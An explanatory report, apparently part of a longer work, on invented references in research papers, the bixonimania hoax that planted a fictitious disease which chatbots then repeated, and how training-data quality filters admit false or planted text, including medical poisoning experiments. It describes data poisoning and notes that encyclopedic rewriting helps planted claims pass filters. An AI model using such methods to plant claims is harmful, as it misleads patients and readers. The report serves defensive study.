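The largest count so far, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The researchers searched for each title in two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1 percent. They used a language model to remove references to websites and other non-academic sources, then searched again with cleaned-up titles, which left 1.54 percent unmatched. Finally, they looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

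An unmatched reference isn't necessarily invented, since it may be badly formatted or name an obscure work. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose sharply from 2023, so Zhao and colleagues used the earlier rate as a baseline and counted only the excess. If *u* is the current unmatched rate and *b* is the baseline, the estimated rate of invented references is *u* − *b*. By August 2025 the estimates were:

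| Collection | Papers examined | Estimated share of references invented | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing preprints) | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law preprints) | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 374,807, a 10% sample | 0.27% | 8,140 |

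If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central. The figure of 8,140 must be scaled up from the sample, because the sample averages fewer than 300,000 references a month, and 0.27 percent of that is only about 800.

The method estimates how many references are invented without identifying which ones. The estimate also includes any other error that grew after 2022, such as a longer delay before new works reach the catalogues. But invention is the most likely main cause, because papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing had more excess references. Across arXiv's subfields, the correlation was 0.44.

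Few of these papers have mostly fake references. On arXiv, the share of papers with at least half their references unmatched rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share with some unmatched, but no more than a tenth, rose by 3.6 points. Someone who spot-checks five references in such a paper will usually find nothing wrong.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. The 30,981 manuscripts that moderators rejected had 4.5 times the rate of invented references found in accepted ones. arXiv's moderation isn't designed to audit reference lists, so the moderators were presumably reacting to other faults in those manuscripts. The researchers also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions, where 85.3 percent of the invented references remained. A reference to an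 obscure but real work would also survive publication, as it should, so this percentage is only as reliable as the method for telling invented references from obscure ones.

### What the matching rule leaves out

In the Google Scholar step, Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference if they found a clearly matching record or consistent evidence that several papers had cited the same title. The second criterion was sensible for older literature, because many real books and reports exist online only as citations and would otherwise count as unmatched.

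But the rule also accepts an invented title once enough papers have copied it. If five papers cite the same invention, all five references can drop out of the count. Let *h* be the true rate of invented references and *r* the share of them that pass because other papers cite the same title. The measured excess is then:

*u* − *b* = *h*(1 − *r*)

To illustrate, if *r* were 20 percent, the true number for 2025 would be 146,932 / 0.8, or about 184,000. Zhao and colleagues found a steep rise in citation-only entries since 2024 in all four collections, so *r* is probably growing. The estimate is therefore likely too low, and by more each year. The measured rate could even level off while the true rate kept rising.

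In effect, the rule counts copies as independent evidence that the work exists.

### Two smaller counts

GhostCite reports a much lower count. It ran a checker on 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, and the checker flagged 2,530 citations whose titles had no close match. Sixteen people reviewed these by hand over about a month and found that 1,301 were valid, 490 were to non-academic sources such as websites, and 739 were invalid. Of the invalid citations, 136 gave wrong details for a real work and 603 were untraceable.

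The untraceable citations in GhostCite are 0.027 percent of the total, compared with Zhao and colleagues' 0.39 percent for arXiv. Several differences could explain the gap. GhostCite averages over six years, most of them before the steepest rise, and covers only papers accepted by selective conferences. Its checker also passed any title at least 90 percent similar to a real one. People confirmed each case, so unusual formatting doesn't inflate the number.

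GhostCite also shows why a baseline is necessary. It found an invalid citation in 0.76 to 0.98 percent of papers each year from 2020 to 2024, and in 1.61 percent in 2025. One 2022 paper cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" from a 2021 conference, but the researchers checked the full proceedings and found no such paper. Because the citing paper appeared before ChatGPT's release, an ordinary human mistake is more likely than an AI fabrication.

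The third count was originally much higher. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter of Bakırçay University reported that 17.0 percent of the citations in 50 surveys of AI research could not be traced. After a reader asked how that figure fitted the paper's own breakdown, İlter (2026) corrected it in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, published in November. The new rate is 0.14 percent, or 13 invented references out of 9,012.

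Most of the difference came from errors in extracting references from PDF files. When the conversion to text lost the space after a DOI, the software attached the next words to it, so the identifier didn't work. The software also mistook fragments of tables or captions for references. Of the 939 citations in the original 17 percent, the new check automatically confirmed 652 as real works, and none turned out to be invented. The software had also extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 surveys, and those 16 contained nine of the 13 references that were actually invented.

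For the correction, İlter read the references from the authors' source files and checked the doubtful ones by hand. Nine of the 13 invented references were what he calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real works into one that doesn't exist. For example, one survey cites the real paper "Self-Refine" with the correct arXiv identifier but invents the authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title. A tool that only tests whether the identifier works would accept it. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine, partly because the altered titles often no longer led to the real work.

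İlter puts the rate between 0.08 and 0.25 percent with 95 percent confidence, but this range treats the references as independent. Eleven of the 13 come from two surveys, so the real uncertainty is greater. One more survey as bad as the worst would have raised the rate to about 0.21 percent. No one else independently checked his verdicts.

İlter concludes that invented references are concentrated in a few papers, while Zhao and colleagues describe them as spread thinly across many, but the two findings are more compatible than they seem. The worst survey in İlter's study had seven invented references out of 336, and the next had four out of 194, about 2 percent in each case. Both surveys would belong to the large group in Zhao and colleagues' study with only a small share of bad references.

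### Why most alarms can be false

Invented references, like retracted papers, are so rare that even a checker with a small error rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 0.3 percent of references are invented, and that a checker catches all of them but also wrongly flags 2 percent of real ones. In 100,000 references, it would flag all 300 invented ones and 1,994 of the 99,700 real ones, so only about 13 percent of its 2,294 flags would be correct.

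In general, if *p* is the share of references that are invented, *s* the share of inventions the checker catches and *f* the share of sound references it wrongly flags, the proportion of alarms that are right is:

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *s* at 100 percent, the result depends mostly on how *p* compares with *f*:

| Share of references invented | Alarms that are right if *f* = 2% | Alarms that are right if *f* = 0.1% |
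|---|---|---|
| 0.14%, as in İlter's surveys | 7% | 58% |
| 0.3% | 13% | 75% |
| 1.91%, the estimate for SSRN | 49% | 95% |
| 50%, as in a list written by a weak model | 98% | 99.9% |

GhostCite's checker shows the same effect in practice. On lists written by language models, where about half the references were invalid, people checked a sample of its alarms and confirmed 98 percent. On published papers, only 29 percent of its alarms were correct, although it wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand valid references. A developer who tests a checker only on model-written lists will therefore greatly overestimate how often its alarms are correct on published papers.

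Real checkers also miss invented references. İlter's first automated pass flagged 49 references, of which only five were invented, and missed the other eight invented ones because their titles resembled real ones. Language models did worse in GhostCite's tests, where 13 models with web search judged 50 valid and 50 invalid references and were right 38 percent of the time on average. Baidu's ERNIE caught all 50 invalid references but also rejected 44 of the 50 valid ones. If 0.3 percent of references were invalid, only about one in 300 of those it rejected would be invalid. GhostCite accessed the models through another company's service, which may not have used their full search tools, and newer models may well do better.

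Each false alarm may lead to an accusation of misconduct. At the 2 percent rate, a paper with 40 sound references has a 55 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98⁴⁰).

### Bixonimania from blog post to retraction

A real reference can also lead to an invented finding. A well-documented example is bixonimania, an eye condition that Almira Osmanovic Thunström's team made up. Many retellings get the order of events wrong.

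The first blog post about bixonimania, an invented disease, appeared in mid-March 2024. The preprint server posted the first paper about it on 26 April and the second on 6 May. *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (2026), published on the medical site KevinMD, dates Copilot's description of bixonimania as a rare condition to 13 April. The article wrongly dates the first preprint to 15 March, so its other dates need care, but Smithsonian magazine also places Copilot's description in April. If the date of 13 April is right, Copilot must have relied on the blog posts alone, which conflicts with the common account, repeated by Victor Tangermann in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, that the chatbots accepted the disease after the preprints appeared.

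*Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024) claims that a program detects bixonimania with 92 percent accuracy, then immediately states that the paper is made up. Both the disease and the paper's listed authors are fictional. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its funding.

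Specialists could also have noticed that the "blue light" in the trial has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which run from green to red. The participants have Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, but the Fitzpatrick scale has only six types, numbered I to VI. But neither abstract mentions the fabrication, so a system that retrieved only the abstract would have missed the clearest warnings.

The preprints also contain invented references. The second cites a 2023 article on "Bixonimania Management", supposedly from the *Journal of Cosmetic Dermatology*, although the team invented the disease in 2024. One entry in the first preprint's reference list is labelled "Fictional Reference". Search engines that turn reference lists into records could create citation-only entries from these references, making it look as if earlier papers had discussed the disease.

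Several chatbots besides Copilot repeated the claim, though not always as readily as the headlines suggest. Some of their answers were to questions that mentioned bixonimania by name. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she described only the symptoms, the chatbots suggested bixonimania after ruling out conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions.

The disease appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*, in November 2024. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reports a study of 250 patients. Periorbital melanosis (POM) is a darkening of the skin around the eyes. One sentence in the article calls bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cites the second preprint. The reference would have passed an automated check, because the preprint existed and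 the link led to it. The study's results didn't depend on the sentence, which may be one reason reviewers missed it.

*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it and only after *Nature* had asked about it. The notice, as quoted by Tangermann, attributed the retraction to "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". On 10 April, the preprint server withdrew the second preprint by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep after it had been online for 23 months, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content".

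The chatbots were still inconsistent that March. ChatGPT's answer to *Nature* called bixonimania "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later it described the disease as real. According to Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn't Exist*, ChatGPT sometimes called it a "proposed subtype", while Copilot called it "not widely recognized". "Proposed subtype" is close to the wording in *Cureus*, which partly supports Osmanovic Thunström's belief that the journal citation helped the claim. A model could also have produced the phrase as a hedge.

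### What a single case can show

A few web pages about bixonimania, an invented disease, were enough to make several chatbots describe it as real, and one peer-reviewed journal published the claim. Very few false claims are this easy to trace, because nobody had used the name before the team invented it, and any text that contains it must ultimately derive from the team's posts.

One case can't show how often planted claims succeed. This one was also unusually easy, because a search for a new word returns only the pages that contain it, and in early 2024 almost all of those came from the people behind the hoax. A false claim about a known disease would have to compete with thousands of accurate pages. The inconsistent answers of March 2026 are weak evidence of progress or decline, because chatbots' answers vary so much.

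A better experiment would use perhaps 20 invented diseases and assign each at random to a blog post, a preprint or no publication at all. The researchers would then ask every chatbot the same questions each week. The unpublished names would serve as a control, because a model may call any plausible medical word a real condition. Gemini's mention of blue light suggests it had found the planted text, but Copilot's vaguer answer could have been a guess. Planting a false citation in a medical journal to complete the experiment would be hard to justify ethically.

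### A check that requires the work itself

A search result shows only that a record exists. The following procedure doesn't accept a reference until someone has found the work:

1. Take the reference from the author's source file or the publisher's structured data if possible, since extracting text from a PDF introduces errors.
2. Look up the DOI or other identifier, and compare both the title and the complete author list with the reference. An identifier that works is not enough.
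3. If this fails, search for the title in several catalogues. Record "not found" only if every search ran properly, and "not checked" if any of them failed.
4. Open the work. A citation-only entry, another paper's reference list or a chatbot's summary doesn't count, however many there are.
5. If no copy turns up, check the contents of the journal volume or conference proceedings named in the reference. For older or printed works, ask a library, or ask the citing author for the copy they used.
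6. Read the methods, funding and acknowledgements, and check that the institution exists. The text must also support the sentence that cites it, and the work needs a retraction check.
7. For a finding, look for someone else who observed it with their own patients, samples or measurements.

Steps 1 to 5 catch invented references, including the chimeric ones if a person reads the entries, but the bixonimania preprints would have passed all five. Step 6 exposes those preprints within minutes, but only because their creators wanted people to notice and included clues such as a mention of the Starship Enterprise. If a forger left out such clues, only step 7 would help. No independent case reports of bixonimania existed in 2024, which is reason enough to doubt a disease supposedly caused by screens that billions of people use.

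Few people can check every reference in a large collection this way. Software can do the first three steps for most of them, as it did for 93 percent of the references in İlter's surveys. People can then concentrate on the references that fail and on the claims that matter. At the pace of GhostCite's review, one person can check about 160 flagged references a month.

Until someone has checked where a missing work should appear, "unverified" is a fairer label than "invented", and the reference shouldn't count as support for anything. Developers of systems that answer questions with citations can apply the same rule by leaving citation-only entries out of the index and letting the model cite only works whose text it has retrieved. If the search finds no such work, the system should report that it found nothing.

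## Choosing a quality filter for a training corpus

A training corpus can contain billions of pages, too many for people to read, so developers leave most of the choice of pages to a quality filter. The filter usually selects pages by style and subject rather than accuracy. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) notes among its limitations that its pipeline favours educational pages but doesn't verify facts, so it may keep misinformation from the web.

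### How a filter is trained

Most filters come from the same five steps:

1. Choose examples of good text.
2. Take a random sample of web pages for contrast. Nobody sorts these pages, so some of them are good too.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.
4. Score every page in the crawl.
5. Set a rule that turns scores into decisions.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes an early version. Its classifier was a logistic regression, which reduces a page to numbers *xᵢ* recording the words it contains, and computes a score between 0 and 1:

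*s* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b* + Σ *wᵢxᵢ*)))

Training adjusts *b* and the weights *wᵢ* until good examples score near 1 and random pages near 0. If the two groups are the same size and the classifier fits well, the score has a simple meaning:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = P(these words | good examples) / P(these words | random web)

The filter's score is a likelihood ratio that measures how closely a page resembles the good examples. A page that says spinach has ten times its real iron content uses almost the same words as a page with the right figure, so the two get almost the same score.

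Instead of using a fixed cut-off, GPT-3's developers drew a random number from a Pareto distribution for each page and kept the page if the number was larger than 1 − *s*. With the software function they used, the chance of keeping a page is (2 − *s*)^(−α), where α controls how strict the filter is. They set α to 9. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an open dataset built with the same rule, used 3.

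| Score | Chance of keeping the page, α = 9 | Chance of keeping the page, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |

The random draw lets in a few pages unlike the good examples. On the Pile's sample of Common Crawl, the stricter setting of 9 would have kept 6.0 percent, and the looser setting of 3 kept 23.9 percent. The Pile's developers chose 3 because it gave them the amount of text they needed, and GPT-3's developers chose 9 to match the scores of one of their reference collections. Neither group based its choice on an estimate of how many errors would get through.

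### What developers have counted as good

GPT-3's quality filter used Wikipedia, books and WebText as its examples of good text. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), WebText consisted of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, or roughly three net votes from users. Many of these pages were mainstream news. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) found that 1 percent of the 311,000 web domains in an open copy of WebText supplied 75 percent of the documents, with the BBC and the Guardian at the top.

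For Meta's first LLaMA model, the good examples were pages that Wikipedia cites as references. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that the developers trained a classifier to separate these pages from random ones and discarded every page it didn't class as a reference.

Later filters mostly moved from encyclopedias towards explanations. DCLM, an open dataset from 2024, used OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with model-written answers, together with posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. FineWeb-Edu, from the same year, had a language model rate sample pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5, then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings. The rating instructions award points for relevance to school subjects, coherence and clear writing, but none for being correct.

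*Olmo 3* describes a complete pipeline that uses these ideas. The developers took DCLM's two sets of good examples and added two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat. Their random web sample came to 30 gigabytes. They sorted pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 quality tiers, which gave them 480 groups to draw from in different amounts. Ranking pages within topics prevents the filter from favouring science pages over cookery pages merely because of their subject. But much of the text in the good examples was now chatbot output, so pages that read like a chatbot's answer score well.

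| Filter | What counts as good | Who or what made that judgement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | Wikipedia, books, pages linked from Reddit | Developers, Wikipedia editors, Reddit voters |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Pages that Wikipedia cites | Wikipedia editors |
| DCLM, 2024 | Answers to instructions, popular Reddit explanations | Developers, Reddit voters |
| FineWeb-Edu, 2024 | Pages with a high educational rating | A language model |
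| Olmo 3, 2025 | DCLM's examples and chatbot conversations | Developers, Reddit voters |

### How a Wikipedia citation can help a page into the corpus

LLaMA's rule adds another step to citogenesis. Once a Wikipedia editor cites a newspaper article that copied an error from Wikipedia, the article qualifies as an example of good text.

Being cited on Wikipedia can help the article pass the filter. If the developers sample it, they train the classifier directly on its wording. Even if they don't, it still scores well because it resembles the other newspaper articles that editors cite. LLaMA's developers also made Wikipedia 4.5 percent of the training mix and trained on it about twice. The model could therefore learn the false statement from both the encyclopedia and its supposed source.

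The direct route is probably rare. *RedPajama* (2024) describes an attempt to rebuild LLaMA's training data. The developers extracted 38 million web addresses from English Wikipedia and crawled 300,000 of the pages, less than 1 percent, to train their classifier. A classifier that looks only at single words also can't memorise many individual pages. *AboutMe* (2024), which compares several filters, used a sample of up to 300 million tokens for its version. LLaMA's developers published no details of their own sample, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much a particular citation mattered.

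The indirect route affects far more pages, including pages Wikipedia has never cited. It also carries over Wikipedia editors' mistakes about sources. For example, a retracted paper counts as a reference until editors remove the citation.

### Reliable and unreliable news get the same scores

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether GPT-3's filter separates reliable from unreliable sources. OpenAI hadn't released the filter, so the researchers rebuilt it from the published description. Their good examples were 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of e-books and the open copy of WebText. The comparison text was 240 million words of Common Crawl from September 2019. The rebuilt filter classified 91.7 percent of new test text correctly.

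They then scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated unreliable. The two distributions of scores did not differ significantly (Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, *p* = 0.085).

A result like this can simply mean that the sample was too small, but here it doesn't. The test is based on *D*, the largest gap between the shares of the two groups that fall below any given score. For large samples of *n*₁ and *n*₂ articles:

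*p* ≈ 2 exp(−2*D*² × *n*₁*n*₂ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂))

With *p* = 0.085 and the two sample sizes, *D* ≈ 0.019. At any threshold, the pass rates for reliable and unreliable outlets would have differed by no more than about two percentage points. The test shows that the filter can't pick out unreliable outlets. It doesn't measure how the filter treats individual false statements, because the ratings apply to outlets, and unreliable outlets also publish many true articles.

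Other things, especially topic, affected the scores far more. Among opinion pieces in American school newspapers, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and an article about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 percentage points, while doubling the length raised it by 9. On essays from an English exam, the question a candidate answered predicted the score much better than the examiners' marks did.

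### Encyclopedic style raises the score

The filter in that test dates from 2020. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, examined three newer classifiers of the educational kind. They took 100,000 random web pages and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite each in the style of Wikipedia. Its instructions were to keep every fact, add nothing and change only style and formatting. All three classifiers gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average:

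| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Low-scoring pages admitted at threshold 3 | Admitted at threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% | About 1% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% | Not given |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% | Not given |

The percentages at threshold 3 refer to pages whose original versions scored 2 or lower. The paper's abstract gives a slightly different result, with FineWeb-Edu's decision reversed on about 7 percent of the pages evaluated. That figure may have been calculated on a different basis, or it may be the one for the Mixtral classifier. Anyone quoting the result should name the classifier and the threshold.

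Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz ran a separate test on FineWeb-Edu alone, with 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas. Average scores rose in every area, but the changes for individual pages varied more. A chatty review of a cup of tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76, just short of the usual threshold, while a teaching resource on binary code fell from 4.17 to 4.15.

Part of the problem is the language model's ratings, which the classifiers learned from. Three people each rated 100 pages using the same instructions as the model, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked the pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

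The experiment shows that anyone who wants to plant a claim can improve its chances of being admitted by writing it up like an encyclopedia entry. It doesn't show that the newly admitted pages were false, and a tidier page may be more useful for teaching. Warnings further down a page may not lower its score, because the three classifiers can take in only 512 tokens at once, a few hundred words. Unless a developer scores long documents in pieces, anything after that has no effect.

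### The case for filtering

The web contains so much junk that most developers filter heavily. Olmo 3's developers started with 252.6 billion documents, and simple rules against spam, repetition, unusual lengths and non-English text removed 84.6 percent of them before any quality classifier ran.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the first open-weight model from the company Reflection, reports how much ordinary English web text remained after each stage of filtering. The pages initially contained 100.8 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates left 47.0 trillion, rule-based filtering left 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier left 6.7 trillion.

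The choice of quality classifier affects how much computing it takes to train a model. Reflection had a strong language model judge several hundred thousand pages and trained a small classifier on the judgements. It then compared this classifier with DCLM's by training models on the pages each one ranked highly. Models trained on DCLM's selection needed 1.35 times as much computing as those trained on Reflection's to predict ordinary web text equally well.

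Better data can also improve a model's factual knowledge. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that Yandex trained two models of the same design on 2 trillion tokens each. The model trained on the newer data mixture averaged 60.1 on four Russian tests of factual knowledge, compared with 55.3 for the other model. The comparison covers the whole mixture, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from filtering.

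Developers disagree, however, about what quality is. Reflection tested DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's classifiers on a small set of pages that its staff had chosen to be tricky, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. Each classifier's score was the probability that it would rank a random good page above a random bad one, so guessing would score 0.5. DCLM's scored 0.65, FineWeb-Edu's 0.52 and Reflection's own 0.91. Reflection's classifier had an advantage because Reflection defined "good" in this test. Still, of these two well-known filters, FineWeb-Edu's was hardly better than guessing at what another developer wanted, and DCLM's was only somewhat better.

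Filters can also remove the most careful writing. Reflection found that a widely used set of filtering rules, at its standard settings, would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in the web pages Reflection had selected on mathematics, code and science.

### Whether filtering still matters with enough computing

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) present the main challenge to filtering. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1 and 50.4 percent of the text. They trained models of several sizes on each version, using progressively longer training runs, and measured how well the models predicted text from three cleaner datasets.

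Unfiltered text was the worst choice when computing was limited, but it beat all five filtered versions when models had at least 330 million parameters and enough training. Even deliberately adding documents with their words in random order eventually improved the larger models' results, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear together in a scrambled sentence.

This is probably because a large model has enough capacity to learn from bad text without losing what it learned from good text, while a small model loses some of it. Filtering also leaves less text, so training repeats pages sooner, and each repetition helps less.

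Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would overtake training on the text kept by one standard filter at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They put the largest current training runs near 5 × 10²⁶, 2,000 times less. The estimate is a long extrapolation, because their largest sample had 10 billion tokens, 24,000 times fewer than the full collection. They expect filtering to remain important while training is limited by computing power.

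Other results support the general direction, if not the exact figure. When Reflection varied how much of its English web text to keep, the best choice grew from the top three of 20 quality tiers in its smallest test to the top six in the largest. It kept nine for the final model. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) compared different strengths of GPT-3's rule on models with 1.3 billion parameters and found that filtering too aggressively hurt performance. A filter's score only approximates quality, so increasingly strict filtering eventually selects text that fits the quirks of the score.

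A model can predict text well and still get facts wrong. Mohri and colleagues accept that a model trained on enough pages saying "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would learn the wrong capital, but they argue that such pages are rare. They had GPT-5 mini sort web pages that matched keywords from exam questions. For medical genetics questions, an average of 2.80 pages per question supported the right answer and 0.23 refuted it. For world religions, the averages were 5.89 and zero.

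That is reassuring for textbook facts, but it leaves open whether the same holds for errors that spread through trusted sources. Exam questions mostly cover facts that published texts agree on and get right. Most of the pages about the spinach decimal point story were wrong, so including a larger share of the web would add more copies of the mistake. Even in medical genetics, about 8 percent of the pages that took a side took the wrong one. Mohri and colleagues call their study an initial one and say that models trained on everything may learn some inaccuracies.

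There is also evidence that false pages do harm that simple questions don't detect. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, compared models trained on false documents with models trained on matching true ones. Some models answered a direct question correctly but made decisions that leaned towards the false claim. If a developer drops a filter because factual test scores haven't fallen, the model may have been harmed in ways those tests don't measure.

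### Rewriting web text is republication

Many developers now enlarge a corpus by having a language model rewrite pages. Each rewrite republishes the original page's claims, usually in a better tone, which can make a doubtful page look more authoritative.

In the tea review, for example, the reviewer wrote "I think because the chocolate chips were in the bottom" to explain why the last sips tasted sweeter. The rewritten version says the position of the chips "resulted in a concentration of sweetness". The model had been told to change only the style, but it presented a guess as an established cause, which Greenberg called transmutation when scientists did it. The page's score rose by 2.24 points. The rewrite does still attribute the praise for the tea to "a user".

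Other kinds of rewriting remove more context. For a late stage of training, Olmo 3's developers used GPT-4o mini to turn Reddit posts and comments from academic forums into multiple-choice questions. The questions made up 5.9 billion of the 100 billion tokens at that stage. This process can turn a commenter's belief into the answer marked correct and leave out the replies that disagreed.

The method works by the usual measure. Adding 5 billion tokens of this data raised scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, by 3 points compared with ordinary web text. But rewriting doesn't always help. When the same developers tried five kinds of model-written text from another dataset, Nemotron, four did worse than natural text, including summaries and lists of extracted knowledge.

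It is much less clear how many errors rewriting adds. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz say that their rewritten pages must contain inaccuracies, but they didn't count them. Olmo 3's tests measured benchmark scores. *InfiX-V1* (2026), on a model from the company InfiX AI, describes more safeguards. Its developers rewrite encyclopedia articles and scientific texts into explanations and problems that are supposed to keep the facts fixed. Automated checks and a language model then assess every sample, and people check some by hand. Code must run and mathematics must pass a verifier, but ordinary prose has no equivalent test, and *InfiX-V1* gives no error rate.

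If a model changes the meaning of 1 percent of the claims it rewrites, and each page contains 30 claims, about 26 percent of the pages (1 − 0.99³⁰) would have at least one new error. Rewriting also duplicates existing errors. If the corpus includes a page and rewrites of it in four formats, the page's mistakes appear five times, and software that removes near-duplicates will probably miss the new versions.

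A developer could measure this on a sample of a few hundred pages. They would list every claim in the original, along with any numbers, sources and hedges such as "may" or "I think", and check whether each appears in the rewrite. They should count changed facts, lost hedges and lost sources separately, because a rewrite can preserve every number and still remove the reason for distrusting them.

### Filters that aim at truth

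A few developers have tried to filter for accuracy directly. Such a filter must compare each page with a reference, and its results can't be more accurate than that reference.

*Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a set of French and English models, describes how the developers had a language model rate 500,000 pages on several qualities, including "factual reliability and use of credible sources", and then trained a small classifier on the ratings. The only check on the facts was what the language model had learned in training. The classifier has to score billions of pages without looking anything up, so it probably learns mainly what accurate pages look like. An article that cites a retracted trial from a famous journal would look well sourced.

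InfiX-V1's developers apply a misinformation classifier even to their pool of Chinese and English websites that they regard as high quality. This is sensible because errors on trusted websites are the most likely to get through an ordinary filter. When the developers think an error can be fixed, they use a strong language model to rewrite the passage.

The description doesn't include the classifier's accuracy or the reference it relies on. If the classifier relies on what it learned from earlier text, it is least likely to catch errors that good sources have repeated for years, because it would have learned them as fact. In the rewriting step, the strong model can also introduce errors by replacing a true statement in text from a trusted site with a false one. Nobody can trace such an error to a publication because no publication printed it.

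Some researchers filter single claims instead of whole pages. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares ways of preparing data for fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training. It starts with documents written by people or by models, removes the claims that a check marks as incorrect, joins the rest, and measures how often the trained model hallucinates. One of the checks uses the model's own estimate of whether a claim is true. This check needs no outside reference, but a model that has already learned "vegetative electron microscopy" is unlikely to reject it.

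Medicine has better references called knowledge graphs, which are databases of relations such as "this drug treats that disease" that software can check claims against. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises an experiment by Alber and colleagues, who replaced 0.001 percent of a training dataset with medical misinformation. Harmful answers rose by 4.8 percent, while scores on standard tests didn't change. A check against a biomedical knowledge graph caught 91.9 percent of the harmful answers, and 81.3 percent of the answers it flagged were harmful. These figures are second-hand and don't quite agree with the combined score given beside them, so they need checking against the original study.

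Alber and colleagues screened the model's answers, and screening a corpus would be harder. If half the answers in their test were harmful, the two percentages imply that the check also flagged about 21 percent of the harmless ones. With the same error rates, in a corpus where 1 percent of medical pages are harmful, only about 4 percent of the flagged pages would be harmful, and deleting them all would remove about a fifth of the harmless pages.

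A wrong entry in the graph does more damage, because the check then works in reverse. Suppose that ten pages state a true claim and two state a false one, and that the check has the error rates above:

| | Pages with the true claim | Pages with the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10 | 2 |
| After filtering, graph correct | 7.9 | 0.2 |
| After filtering, graph wrong | 0.8 | 1.6 |

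With the wrong entry in the graph, the check raises the false claim from a small minority of pages to a majority. An ordinary quality filter wouldn't do this, because it lets true and false pages through at similar rates. Wrong entries are quite likely in areas where the literature has changed, for example when a journal retracts a trial after someone has added its result to the graph. The check would then delete the pages that report the correction.

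### Testing a filter before using it

A developer can learn most of what matters about a filter from a few thousand pages before running it on billions:

1. Take pages that are known to be correct and change one fact in each, such as a number or a name. If the scores of the two versions are nearly the same, the filter offers no protection against errors, and other checks have to provide it.
2. Rewrite some rejected pages in encyclopedic style and count how many now pass. This estimates how easily someone could get planted text through.
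3. Score corrections, retraction notices and debunking articles alongside the texts they correct. Notices are short, and the GPT-3 filter gave longer texts higher scores, so a similar filter could keep a retracted paper and drop its notice.
4. Compare several thresholds at more than one model size, because the best share to keep seems to grow with the size of the training run.
5. If the filter judges truth, record what it compares pages with and when that reference was last updated. Have someone who knows the subject read a sample of the pages it rejects.

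Truth filters are likely to flag sound pages often, so it makes more sense to have people review the flagged pages than to delete them automatically. If a model rewrites a page to correct it, the developer should keep the original and a record of each change in order to reverse any mistaken correction before the next training run.

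## Handling copies and source labels in training

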